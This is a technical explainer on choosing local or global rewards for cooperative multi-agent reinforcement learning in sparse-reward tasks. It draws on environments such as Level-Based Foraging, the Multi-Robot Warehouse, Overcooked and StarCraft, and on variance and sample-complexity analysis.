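# Local and global rewards in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning when rewards are sparse

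## Local rewards, global rewards and sparse tasks

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents (programs that choose actions) to do one job together. Each agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that brought more of it. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) lists autonomous driving, voltage control on power networks and the coordination of swarms as applications. When there is more than one agent, the designer has to decide which agents get the reward.

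Suppose three robots forage for food on a grid, and one picks some up while the other two wander elsewhere. A *local reward*, which some papers call an individual reward, is credited to one agent, in this case the robot that found the food. A *global reward*, also called a team reward or shared reward, is a single number given to every agent, whoever earned it. The local reward identifies the robot that did something useful but gives it no incentive to help its teammates. With a global reward, every robot has an incentive to help the team succeed, but the learning algorithm also reinforces whatever the two wandering robots happened to be doing.

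The choice matters most when rewards are rare, because then the agents have very little else to learn from.

### The cooperative setting

*Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020) uses a standard model, the Markov game, with N agents. At each time step, agent i receives an observation o_i, which may show only part of the state, and picks an action a_i. In response to the joint action (a_1, ..., a_N), the environment moves to a new state and gives each agent i a local reward r_i. This repeats until the episode ends. When every agent receives the same reward and sees only part of the state, researchers usually call the model a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

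Le and Ta define the global reward at each step as the sum of the local ones:

r = r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_N

Some implementations define the global reward as the mean of the local rewards r_i instead of their sum, which divides it by N and leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged. Agent i's return, J_i, is the sum of its rewards r_i over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ just below 1 so that later rewards count slightly less. The *team return* J is the sum of all the J_i. An agent that trains on local rewards tries to raise its own J_i, taking its teammates' behaviour as given, while an agent that trains on the global reward tries to raise J.

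Whichever reward the agents train on, the designer judges them by team return. When a paper reports that local rewards did better, it therefore means that agents who each learned from their own r_i collected more *in total*. *LLM-ALSO* (2026) trains its agents with extra, artificial rewards that guide them towards the goal, but switches those rewards off for testing so that every method faces the original sparse reward. Under a global reward, each of three agents receives the full amount, so adding up what the agents received counts every success three times. Team return has to be calculated from the local rewards, or from one copy of the global one.

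### Sparse rewards and credit assignment

To see where the reward enters learning, take the actor-critic method that Christianos and colleagues build on. Each agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action, and a critic V, which estimates how much reward is still to come. After each step the algorithm computes

δ = r + γV(o') − V(o)

where o is the observation before the action and o' the one after it. If δ is positive, things went better than the critic expected, and the action becomes more likely. If δ is negative, it becomes less likely. The choice between local and global rewards is a choice of which number to put in for r. Everything else in the formula can stay as it is.

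A reward is *sparse* when it is zero at almost every step, so untrained agents rarely receive anything else. When r is zero and the critic has learned to predict zero, δ is also zero, and the agents get no guidance until one of them succeeds by chance. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which a team learns a series of kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, shows how much sparsity can reduce performance. Agents scored 0.90 with a shared reward for intermediate steps as well as deliveries, but 0.19 with a shared reward for successful deliveries only. Both teams trained on a global reward, so the gap comes from sparsity. Random actions rarely complete a delivery, even in the easiest kitchens.

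When a reward does arrive, the algorithm has to work out which agent's action caused it, and at which step. This two-part problem is called *credit assignment*.

Credit assignment across agents is hard with a global reward because the reward mixes everyone's contributions, so it is a noisy signal for each agent. A local reward removes most of this difficulty, but some remains, since an agent's own reward can depend on a teammate arriving at the right moment.

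Assigning credit across time is a problem even for a single agent, and local rewards don't help with it. If a robot delivers a shelf at step 300, the turn it took at step 100 may have been essential or irrelevant. Christianos and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a delivery 200 steps away counts for only about 0.13 of its value. Their agents also computed learning targets over five steps at a time, so a delivery directly strengthens only the last few actions before it. Earlier actions gain credit once the critic has learned that standing near the goal with the right shelf is valuable. Learning this takes many deliveries, which are rare in a sparse task.

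### The main families of algorithm

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, sort the common methods into three classes.

In *independent learning*, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and treats its teammates as part of the environment. The usual versions are IQL, which learns a value for each action; IA2C, an actor-critic method; and IPPO, an actor-critic method that limits how far one update can move the policy.

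With a *centralised critic*, each agent has its own policy, but the value estimate can use information about the whole environment during training. After training, the agents no longer need the critic, and each acts on its own observations. MAA2C and MAPPO are the versions of IA2C and IPPO with a centralised critic.

*Value decomposition* learns one value for the whole team, built from per-agent values. VDN adds the per-agent values. QMIX combines them with a small network, constrained so that the best joint action is the one in which every agent picks its own best action.

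*Parameter sharing* can be combined with any of these. All agents use one neural network, which learns from the experience of every agent. The network often takes the agent's number as an extra input so that agents can still behave differently.

The algorithm families differ in which rewards they can use. Independent learners and centralised critics work with either local or global rewards, and Le and Ta run both IPPO and MAPPO on both. Value decomposition in its usual form needs a global reward. Christianos and colleagues had to change environments with separate rewards to return the sum of those rewards before they could run QMIX. An experiment that compares independent learners on local rewards with QMIX on a global reward therefore changes both the algorithm and the reward, so it cannot separate their effects.

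### Level-Based Foraging

Much of the evidence on sparse cooperative tasks comes from two simulated environments. Papoudakis and colleagues and Christianos and colleagues both describe the rules of each. Level-Based Foraging (LBF) has the less sparse rewards of the two.

The environment scatters agents and food items over a square grid and gives each a level. An agent can move in four directions, stand still, or try to load a food item in a neighbouring cell. Loading works only if the levels of the agents loading the item together add up to at least the item's level. So a low-level item may need only one agent, while a high-level item may need two or three at once. The episode ends when the food is gone or time runs out. Christianos and colleagues allow 25 steps, while the default given in the documentation for the *lb foraging* software on GitHub is 50.

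A task's name gives its settings. For example, 15x15-3p-4f has a 15 by 15 grid, 3 agents (p for players) and 4 foods. The ending "-coop", or "c" in some papers, means that all the agents must collect each food together, and "2s" means that agents see only two cells in each direction.

When a group loads an item, each member i receives

r_i = (food level × agent level) / (sum of all food levels × sum of the loading agents' levels)

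Suppose the grid holds foods of levels 3, 2 and 1, which sum to 6. Agent A has level 1, and agents B and C have level 2. A and B load the level-3 food together while C is elsewhere. A's and B's levels sum to 3, so with local rewards A receives (3 × 1) / (6 × 3) = 1/6, B receives (3 × 2) / (6 × 3) = 1/3, and C receives nothing. With a global reward, all three agents receive the sum, 1/2.

Le and Ta also test a harsher version of the rule, in which the highest-level agent in the loading group takes everything. The same event then looks like this:

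| Agent | Level | Action | Local reward, standard rule | Local reward, winner takes all | Global reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | loads the food | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 2 | loads the food | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 2 | is elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The team has done equally well under either rule, and the global reward is the same however the local rewards split the food.

Dividing by the sum of food levels makes a fully solved episode worth 1 to the team. Here the level-2 and level-1 foods would add 1/3 and 1/6 to the 1/2 already earned. Dividing by the sum of the loading agents' levels lets an agent earn local reward by joining in when it isn't needed. If C had done so, the loading levels would have summed to 5, and the shares would have been 1/10 for A and 1/5 each for B and C. The team would still have earned 1/2, so C's local reward of 1/5 would have come entirely from its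 teammates' shares.

That formula describes the rewards the environment can provide, but the experimenter chooses which rewards the agents train on. Christianos and colleagues trained their independent learners on the separate rewards, while Papoudakis and colleagues gave all agents identical rewards in every task. LBF also has a shared-reward setting, which its documentation recommends as a credit assignment problem. Two papers can therefore use different training rewards for a task with the same name.

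The sparsity of rewards in LBF depends mostly on the size of the grid and the amount of food. On an 8 by 8 grid with 2 foods, at most 8 of the 64 cells are next to food, or one in eight. On a 15 by 15 grid with 4 foods, at most 16 of the 225 cells are, or about one in fourteen. An agent that wanders at random also has to choose "load" out of six actions, so on the larger grid it tries to load food on roughly 1 step in 85. One such attempt collects the item if it is within the agent's level.

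Joint loads are far rarer. Both agents have to stand next to the same item and choose "load" on the same step. By a rough count that treats positions as random, a given pair does this on about 1 step in 38,000 on the larger grid. This is why the "-coop" versions are much harder than their grid size suggests. None of the algorithms Papoudakis and colleagues tested learned a "-coop" version with three or more agents.

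More food makes rewards more frequent but smaller, since the total reward stays at 1. The time limit also matters, because crossing a 15 by 15 grid from corner to corner takes 28 moves, more than a 25-step episode allows.

### Multi-Robot Warehouse

The Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE) has sparser rewards. Robots move around a grid of shelves, and a fixed number R of shelves are requested at any time. A robot can turn left, turn right, move forward, or load and unload a shelf. It earns a reward of 1 only when it brings a requested shelf to a goal location, after which the environment requests a new shelf at random. Under local rewards the delivering robot receives the reward, and under a global reward every robot does.

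To earn that 1, a robot has to get underneath a requested shelf, load it, and carry it to the goal. An empty robot can pass beneath the shelves, but a loaded one has to keep to the corridors. After the delivery, the robot must find an empty place to put the shelf down before it can fetch another. *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments*, an introduction from the developers, describes this return trip as a major difficulty and a cause of the very sparse reward. Throughout, the robot sees only the 3 by 3 square around itself. In most LBF tasks, by contrast, the agents see the whole grid, and one correct action next to a food item can be enough to earn a reward.

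Papoudakis and colleagues therefore class both environments as sparse, and RWARE as the sparser of the two. RWARE episodes last 500 steps by default, and the usual score is the team's total number of deliveries, undiscounted.

The size of the warehouse and the number of requests, R, control how rare the reward is. The current documentation, PyPI's *Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)*, lists four sizes: tiny (10 by 11), small (10 by 20), medium (16 by 20) and large (16 by 29). Papoudakis and colleagues give tiny as 11 by 11 and small as 11 by 20, which matters when comparing papers. By default, R equals the number of robots, N. The "easy" versions use 2N and the "hard" ones N/2. A tiny warehouse holds a few dozen shelves and a large one more than two hundred. With two robots and default requests, a robot that picks up a shelf at random has the right one about one time in twenty in the tiny warehouse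 and closer to one in a hundred in the large one. Because R depends on N, adding robots also adds requests unless the experimenter fixes R.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Warehouse Automation* (Allman, Thang and colleagues, 2025) reports that robots acting at random receive a reward of about 0.05 per episode with two robots in the tiny warehouse, and 0.02 with four robots in the small one. At 500 steps an episode, these rewards correspond to roughly one delivery every 10,000 steps on the tiny map and one every 25,000 on the small one. The figures come from student coursework and have no error bars, so only their order of magnitude is safe to use.

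These figures imply that an untrained robot in the small warehouse receives a local reward about once in 200 episodes. It receives a global reward about once in 50, but three out of four of those are for another robot's delivery.

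## Checking that per-agent rewards serve the team's goal

A local reward is *aligned* if an agent that raises its own reward also raises the team return. A designer should check this before training, because more training on a misaligned reward only makes the agents better at something the designer doesn't want.

The check looks at one agent at a time. Keep the teammates' behaviour fixed, let agent i change what it does, and see what happens to everyone's returns. Because the team return is the sum of the agents' returns,

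change in J = change in J_i + change in the teammates' returns

Agent i learns only from changes in its own return, J_i. If an action raises J_i by 1 but lowers its teammates' combined return by 3, the agent learns to take it even though the team is worse off. If an action helps its teammates without changing J_i, the agent can't learn to prefer it to a useless one. A global reward always avoids both problems because every agent receives the team's reward.

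*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* calls a system *factored* if an agent can't lower the world utility (the team return) by raising its own. It also warns against a weaker test, which requires only that any change that benefits every agent also benefits the team. Some systems pass this test and still quickly settle at the worst possible team result. When the team return J is the sum of the agents' local returns J_i, J must rise if every J_i does, so every set of local rewards passes and the test can't separate good ones from bad ones.

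### Questions to ask about a reward

A designer can find most problems by going through the events that pay a reward and asking a few questions about each.

- Can an agent collect a reward that a teammate would have earned anyway? In LBF, an agent can join a load that doesn't need it and take a share. In RWARE, as Christianos and colleagues observed, a robot that learns early can make all the deliveries itself, which leaves the slower robots with few rewards to learn from.
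- Can an agent push a cost onto a teammate? *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022) gives the example of traffic signals that each earn a reward for keeping their own queue short. A signal could do that by releasing cars into the next junction's queue.
- Does the team need work that earns the worker nothing? An agent can then decline to help at no cost to itself. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) makes this the main objection to local rewards: the agents have no rational incentive to help each other and often become greedy.
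- Does joint work pay each participant at least what it could earn alone? If not, somebody will drop out. Christianos and colleagues saw LBF agents turn to food they could collect by themselves, more often when their teammates had not yet learned to be useful.
- Can the whole team earn reward without getting closer to the goal? *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents in the combat game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some of those units have shields that grow back. The agents learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again, instead of finishing the enemy off.

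A global reward would not fix the StarCraft problem, because the total reward was wrong however it was divided among the agents. It makes sense to check the total before checking how it is divided.

When there are many small bonuses, it is easy to miss a bad one by inspection. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, replaced part of this inspection with a measurement in Overcooked, a game in which two chefs put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it. Starting from a recorded moment in a game, they ran the simulator forward one step twice, once with a chef using the object in front of it and once with both chefs standing still. The difference in that chef's reward shows whether the reward favours the action. They compared this difference with a judgement made in advance that the reward should favour starting or collecting a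 soup that matches an order, and discourage doing so for a soup that doesn't.

The simulator's built-in bonuses did not serve the team's goal. They gave 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, even if the soup was worth nothing. Agents trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, all of them worthless. Most contained a single onion when the recipe needed three.

The same study looked at an LBF task in which two agents must load every food together. A hand-written bonus rewarded each agent for approaching its nearest food. The bonus averaged +0.056 even on steps where this took the pair further from a food they could both reach. In the repaired reward, the average on those steps was −0.010. The final return rose from 0.664 to 0.882, although the repair also changed other parts of the reward.

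A one-step replay shows only the immediate effect of an action. In one trial run, Urgun and Gungor added penalties for worthless soups. The replay then gave the correct result for both kinds of mistake, but the chefs delivered nothing.

### A two-agent example

Suppose a strong agent and a weak agent each choose between working alone and trying to work together. An agent that works alone gets a reward of 1. If both try to work together, they get 4 in total. An agent that tries to work together while the other works alone gets 0.

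The designer still has to decide how to divide the 4. The table gives the stronger agent's reward, then the weaker agent's, under three rules.

| Stronger agent | Weaker agent | Stronger takes all | Split 2:1 by level | Global reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alone | alone | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| joint | alone | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| alone | joint | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| joint | joint | 4, 0 | 8/3, 4/3 | 4, 4 |

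If the stronger agent receives the full reward of 4, the weaker one earns 1 by working alone and 0 by joining, whatever its partner does, so it will always work alone. The stronger agent then has no partner and also does best by working alone, so the team gets 2 instead of 4.

With the 2:1 split, the weaker agent earns 4/3 from joint work, more than the 1 it could earn alone. Changing only the division of the reward has made joint work an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing its choice while the other keeps its own. Le and Ta built the harsher rule into three of their LBF tasks, and agents with local rewards failed on two of them.

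Dividing the reward by level doesn't always work either. Agents keep working together only if each gets at least 1 of the 4 units of reward. If their levels are 4 and 1, the weaker agent gets only 4/5 of a unit, so it goes back to working alone. The standard LBF rule can therefore serve the team's goal for one pair of agents but not for another in the same task.

Working alone also remains an equilibrium under the 2:1 split. If the weaker agent tries joint work while its partner is working alone, its reward drops from 1 to 0. The global reward has the same problem, since one agent's switch to joint work lowers the team's total from 2 to 1, so even agents with perfectly aligned rewards can get stuck working alone.

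How easily the agents get stuck working alone depends on the reward rule. Let p be the probability that the partner chooses joint work. Under the 2:1 split, joint work gives the stronger agent a higher average reward than working alone if p is above 3/8, but the weaker agent needs p above 3/4. Under the global reward, both need only p above 1/4. Untrained agents choose roughly at random, so p starts near 1/2, and with the global reward both agents learn to work together. With the 2:1 split, the stronger agent starts to favour joint work while the weaker one starts to favour working alone, and the outcome depends on which agent changes faster.

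A designer should check that the good outcome is an equilibrium and that agents who begin by acting at random have an incentive to move towards it.

### Stealing kills

In combat games, an agent with its own reward can gain at a teammate's expense. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), each agent controls one unit in a battle. By default, the agents share a reward for damage dealt and enemies killed, plus a bonus for winning, so it makes no difference who fires the last shot.

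To test local rewards, Le and Ta modified SMAClite, an open-source version of the benchmark. They give the reward for damage to the agent that caused it and divide shared rewards, such as the one for winning, evenly. A kill also brings a large reward, which they note can encourage agents to steal kills from each other.

In a made-up example, an enemy has 40 hit points and each shot removes 10. Agents receive a reward of 1 per point of damage and an extra 50 for a kill. Agent A fires three shots and receives 30. Agent B holds its fire until the enemy is nearly dead, fires once, and receives 60. The team's total is 90, the same as if A had also fired the last shot, so B's 60 is reward that A would otherwise have received.

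Waiting hurts the team. If both agents had fired from the start, the enemy would have died after two steps instead of four and had less time to shoot back. If each agent learns to wait for the other to do the early work, the battle goes even worse.

This incentive doesn't determine which reward works better in practice. In Le and Ta's experiments, MAPPO did better with global rewards in a battle of 25 marines against 30, but better with local rewards on another map, called corridor.

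*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), on the OpenAI system that played the five-a-side game Dota 2, shows how designers can set credit separately for each event. A hero that lands the final blow on an enemy unit gains gold and experience, and the reward counts both, so the designers subtracted 0.16 from that hero's reward to keep the total from being very high. Rewards for destroying towers and winning the game went to all five heroes.

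### Evidence from Overcooked

The *MEAL* experiment that found a gap between dense and sparse shared rewards also tested dense individual rewards, where each agent earned reward only for its own actions. Each delivery earned 20 points in every mode. The dense modes added 3 points for putting an onion in the pot, 3 for picking up a plate and 5 for picking up the soup.

The score is the number of soups delivered divided by the number one perfect cook could deliver alone, averaged over all the kitchens at the end of training. A score of 1 means the two agents together did as well, on average, as one perfect cook.

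| Rewards | Score (95% interval) | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, shared | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Dense, individual | 0.84 ± 0.08 | 0.08 ± 0.07 |
| Sparse, shared | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Sparse, individual | not run | not run |

The two dense-reward modes have similar results, with overlapping intervals. Part of the gap may also come from forgetting rather than cooperation, because the agents learned the kitchens one after another and those with individual rewards lost more of their skill in the earlier ones.

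Individual rewards led to better solutions in some kitchens. The two agents competed to earn their own bonuses, so they used different onion piles and pots and worked in parallel. In other cases, this competition kept them from settling on a stable way of working.

This is weak evidence that individual rewards are safe. The kitchens were the easiest in the benchmark, and one agent can often make soup in them without help, so an agent that pursues only its own reward does little harm. The study also lacks the fourth condition, sparse individual rewards, which matters most for sparse tasks. In that condition, an agent that filled the pot would earn nothing when its teammate delivered the soup.

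Urgun and Gungor tested agents in Forced Coordination, a kitchen layout where two chefs must cooperate because a counter separates them. One chef has the onions and dishes and must pass them across the counter to the other, who has the pot. A correct soup earns a reward of 20, split equally between the chefs. The agents used a version of MAPPO in which each agent learns from its own reward.

The experiment changed only who received the bonuses for intermediate steps. In one comparison, the built-in bonuses went either to the chef who performed the action or in equal halves to both chefs. The other comparison used a reward that a language model had repaired. When the cook put a useful onion in the pot, this reward gave 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. The control gave all 6 to the cook and left the other reward terms unchanged. In a replay of 120,000 steps, the team's total bonus was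 the same under both rewards.

| Bonuses | Shared credit | Credit to the acting chef only |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 65.6 | 0.4 |
| Repaired | about 68 | 0.4 |

Each correct soup is worth 20 points, so the returns correspond to a drop from more than three correct soups per episode to about one every fifty episodes. The return fell in all five training runs of each comparison. With the repaired reward, useful onion placements dropped from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, as the supplier largely stopped supplying onions.

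Each correct soup still gave the supplier 10 points, so supplying onions would have raised its own return if the pair had already known how to make soup. But the agents first had to discover the whole sequence, and along the way the bonus for each onion went to the cook. The alignment check therefore needs to cover the intermediate bonuses as well as the final reward.

The result comes from one layout with two agents, and each run lasted about 400,000 steps. The *MEAL* agents had 100 million steps per kitchen, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. The effect also depends on the chefs learning from separate rewards, because moving points from one to the other would not change the global reward.

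### Aligned rewards can be too rare

Even when a reward is aligned with the team's goal, agents must receive it often enough to learn. Urgun and Gungor also trained the chefs with rewards only for deliveries, split equally, so the two chefs' interests were identical. The chefs scored 0.0 both in Forced Coordination and in a second kitchen where each could make soup alone. With shared bonuses for intermediate steps, the same learner scored 194.8 in the second kitchen.

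On the LBF task, rewards for collecting food were enough without bonuses. The agents reached 0.704 out of 1, although results varied widely between runs. Episodes last 50 steps and a successful load is rewarded immediately, so random behaviour is more likely to produce a reward than in a kitchen task that requires a long sequence of correct actions.

Christianos and colleagues tested a pursuit task in which at least two of three predators must reach the prey together. Each successful predator earns 1, so an agent gains nothing by abandoning its partner at the last moment. Independent learners still averaged a return of −0.04, which is negative because of penalties for leaving the map. Agents that also learned from each other's experience reached 1.93 with the same rewards. The independent learners had rewards that matched the team's goal, but they almost never caught the prey, so they had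 little chance to learn from those rewards.

Credit assignment is a separate problem from alignment. *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the term *learnability* for how strongly an agent's reward depends on its own actions rather than its teammates'. A global reward is perfectly aligned with the team's goal, but its learnability falls as the team grows.

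*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* argues that a designer generally can't have both perfect alignment and perfect learnability, and should put more weight on alignment as the agents approach an equilibrium. Difference rewards, which are based on what each agent adds to the team's result, and blends of local and global rewards are attempts to get enough of both.

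## Estimating what a shared reward costs in training data

With a global reward, each agent learns partly from rewards it did not help earn, and a short calculation shows how much extra data this requires.

### Cross terms in the policy gradient

Actor-critic methods are *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the parameters θ_i of each agent's policy in the direction that raises the expected return. Take an episode with a single step. Agent j's expected local reward, J_j, is the sum over all joint actions of

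π_1(a_1) × ... × π_N(a_N) × r_j(a_1, ..., a_N)

where π_k(a_k) is the probability that agent k picks action a_k. If each agent has its own parameters, only π_i depends on θ_i. The derivative of π_i equals π_i times the derivative of log π_i, so differentiating the sum gives

∇_i J_j = E[s_i × r_j], with s_i = ∇_i log π_i(a_i)

Here ∇_i is the derivative with respect to θ_i, and E is the average over the agents' actions. The *score* s_i is the change in θ_i that makes the chosen action more likely. A learning algorithm estimates the average by playing episodes and multiplying each score by the reward that followed. In longer episodes, the same formula applies at every step, with r_j replaced by G_j, the discounted reward that agent j collects from that step onwards.

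With a local reward, agent i's estimate is s_i G_i. With a global reward it is

s_i (G_1 + ... + G_N) = s_i G_i + (the sum of s_i G_j over all teammates j)

The products s_i G_j are the *cross terms*, which multiply agent i's action by other agents' rewards. Training on local rewards drops all of them.

Suppose agent i's action has no effect on agent j's rewards. Then s_i and G_j are independent, so the average of their product is E[s_i] × E[G_j]. The probabilities of agent i's actions add up to 1, so raising some must lower others. This makes E[s_i] exactly 0, and the cross term averages to zero. In a single episode, though, it usually isn't zero. If a teammate delivers a shelf just after robot i turns left, the update makes turning left more likely. These accidental changes add noise to the updates and cancel out only over many episodes.

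If agent i's action affects agent j, the average cross term is the gradient of j's return with respect to i's policy. It measures the effect on teammates' returns that the alignment check tests for, and it is the only part of the gradient that can teach an agent to help others at no gain to itself. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, shared credit passed the cook's onion bonus to the supplier through this term.

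### A sparse example with four separate learners

Suppose N agents each choose between two actions in a one-step episode. The right action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.02, and the wrong one always gives 0. The agents don't affect each other, so all the cross terms are noise. Each agent picks the right action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its own parameter. At the start θ = 0, so both actions are equally likely, and the score is +1/2 for the right action and −1/2 for the wrong one. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, the mean reward, from the reward before multiplying by the score. This leaves the average gradient unchanged because the average score is zero.

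The signal is the average gradient. An agent picks the right action half the time, and when it does, its score is 1/2 and its chance of being rewarded is 0.02. The signal is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.02 = 0.005 under both rewards.

The noise is the spread of the estimate around that average. An agent's local reward is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The global reward is the sum of N such independent rewards, so its variance is N times as large. The squared score is always 1/4, and the variance of the gradient estimate is a quarter of the reward's variance, minus the square of the signal. Averaging over m episodes divides this variance by m, so the noise equals the signal when m is the variance divided by the squared signal.

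| Step | Local reward | Global reward, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Variance of the reward | 0.0099 | 0.0396 |
| A quarter of that | 0.002475 | 0.0099 |
| Minus the squared signal (0.000025) | 0.00245 | 0.009875 |
| Divided by the squared signal | 98 episodes | 395 episodes |

For any N, the global reward requires 99N − 1 episodes, so ten agents would need 989. Using the mean of the rewards instead of the sum divides both signal and noise by N, so the number of episodes stays the same.

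Counting successes gives the same answer. In 395 episodes each of the four agents succeeds about 4 times, and each success pushes that agent towards the right action. Its three teammates together succeed about 12 times, and each of their successes pushes it one way or the other at random. The 12 random pushes and the chance variation in the agent's own 4 successes have a combined spread of about √(12 + 4) = 4, which is as large as the 4 useful pushes combined.

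If the agents stopped after 98 episodes, which is enough with local rewards, the signal under a global reward would be half the size of the noise. Under a normal approximation, each agent would then move towards the wrong action about 31% of the time.

A better critic wouldn't help much here. Even a baseline that used every teammate's action would only reduce the 395 episodes to 392, because nearly all the noise comes from whether a right action happens to be rewarded. A critic can help more in a longer task. If its input shows a teammate carrying a requested shelf towards the goal, it can predict the reward, and δ will be small when the reward arrives. But the critic has to learn this from the same rare deliveries.

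The arithmetic also assumes that each agent has its own parameters, since with a shared network a teammate's success can be useful evidence too.

Suppose instead that the task is joint, so that the team receives a reward of 1, with certainty, only when all N agents choose correctly. Without a baseline, the signal matches the noise after 2^N − 1 episodes, which is 15 for four agents and 1,023 for ten. Splitting the reward equally into local rewards doesn't help, because each agent still receives its share only when everyone is right. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) proves a similar effect in a cooperative game with binary actions, where the probability of a gradient step in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. The variance of the gradient falls too, so variance alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is.

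### Measurements of the noise

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the variance of one agent's gradient under a shared reward as approximately

(noise from its own exploration) + (N − 1) × (noise from each other agent)

They credit this to a 2021 analysis by Kuba and colleagues. The four-agent example fits the analysis, with 0.00245 for the agent itself and 0.002475 for each teammate.

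They then measured the variance in a one-step game where each of N agents sends one unit of demand to one of N resources, and all agents share the congestion cost. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, an increase of about 640 times for 300 times as many agents. The variance of a guidance signal that covered only the resources an agent could affect levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards. Because agents receive a cost in every episode, this game shows how the noise grows with team size but not what happens when rewards are rare.

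*Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (2021) compares gradients with and without the cross terms of unrelated agents on a task with paired agents, using the same policy and critic networks for both and 100 independent episodes for each estimate. The variance was lower without those terms. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives bounds on the reduction in variance, including a lower bound that stays above zero as long as the agents' policies and values vary enough, for example while all of them are exploring.

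### A limit on any method that sees only the global reward

*On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) proves a limit that applies to every algorithm that learns from the global reward alone, including value decomposition, centralised critics and independent learners. Some of these algorithms might get more out of a global reward than the policy gradient does, but the limit still applies to them.

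The proof uses a one-step game with n agents, each of which has two actions. For each agent, a coin flip decides in advance which action gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0, and the rewards are deterministic after that. The algorithm can try any joint action, but after each trial it receives only the global reward, here the fraction of agents that chose correctly.

The proof works by counting. The fraction can take only n + 1 values (0/n, 1/n, ..., n/n), so after m trials there are at most (n + 1)^m possible records. An algorithm that uses no randomness turns each record into one final policy, so it can produce at most (n + 1)^m different policies.

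Any fixed policy gets about half the agents right in a randomly drawn game. The chance that it gets at least 90% right is at most e^(−0.32n), by a standard inequality for averages of independent coin flips. The chance that even one of the algorithm's possible policies gets 90% right is therefore at most

(n + 1)^m × e^(−0.32n)

Unless this is at least 1/4, the algorithm fails in more than three quarters of the games. Taking natural logarithms and solving for m gives

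m ≥ (0.32n + log(1/4)) / log(n + 1)

For any ε below 0.05, if the algorithm has fewer trials than this, there is at least one game in which it fails to get within ε of the best possible reward. Bagnell and Ng extend the result to randomized algorithms. One inequality in the published proof is reversed, but the theorem still holds.

| Agents n | Minimum number of trials m |
|---|---|
| 4 | below zero, so no limit |
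| 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 6.6 |
| 400 | 21 |
| 100,000 | about 2,780 |

The theorem gives no guarantee for teams of the size usual in LBF and RWARE, so it can't explain why four robots learned slowly from a global reward. The fourfold increase in training data in the sparse example came from random rewards, which the theorem's game doesn't have.

The paper describes the result more loosely. It gives the example of 100,000 traffic lights and suggests that learning may take on the order of 100,000 days, with one trial a day. That is about 36 times the proved minimum for any method, which is about 2,780 trials. It is close to the number needed by a very simple method that tries any joint action, then changes one light at a time and checks whether the global reward goes up or down. This method finds every right action in n + 1 trials.

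With local rewards, the same game takes one trial. Each agent tries an action and receives a reward of 1 if it was right. If the reward is 0, the other action is right.

### What local rewards can achieve

Bagnell and Ng also show that in a much wider class of tasks, with many steps and agents that influence their neighbours, the number of trials needs to grow only as log n if the algorithm receives the local rewards. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 doubles log n.

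The algorithm is given each agent's neighbours and starts by running an exploration policy. It records how often each local situation led to each next state and reward, builds a model of the task from these counts, and then looks for the policy with the best team return in the model. Every agent collects data in every trial, so adding agents doesn't reduce the number of examples each one gets. Adding agents does increase the number of estimates that could be wrong, but the chance of a large error in any one estimate falls exponentially with the number of examples. The number of examples therefore only has to grow as log n, where n is the number of agents, to keep all the estimates accurate.

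The algorithm in this result uses the local rewards as information about where the team's reward comes from, and it still maximises the team return. The result therefore doesn't quite support training each agent on its own reward, though it is often read that way. Agents that each try to raise only their own r_i can use less data and still learn to steal food or stop passing onions.

For sparse tasks, the assumption about exploration matters more. In each trial, the exploration policy must have some minimum probability of reaching every local situation an agent can face, whatever its neighbours are doing, and of trying every action there. The required number of trials grows as this probability shrinks. Bagnell and Ng acknowledge that this assumption is fairly strong and make it to separate exploration from the question of how much data an algorithm needs.

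Agents in a sparse task lack good exploration. By the rough figures given earlier, an untrained robot in the small warehouse earns a local reward about once in 200 episodes. Collecting fifty examples of its own deliveries would therefore take about 10,000 episodes of random play, however well the algorithm uses them. The log n result limits the number of examples needed but does not reduce the number of episodes it takes to collect each one.

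Bagnell and Ng note in a footnote that random actions can always serve as the exploration policy. The data required then has the same dependence on log n but a much worse dependence on episode length and neighbourhood size, so this option is of little use in a warehouse where episodes last 500 steps.

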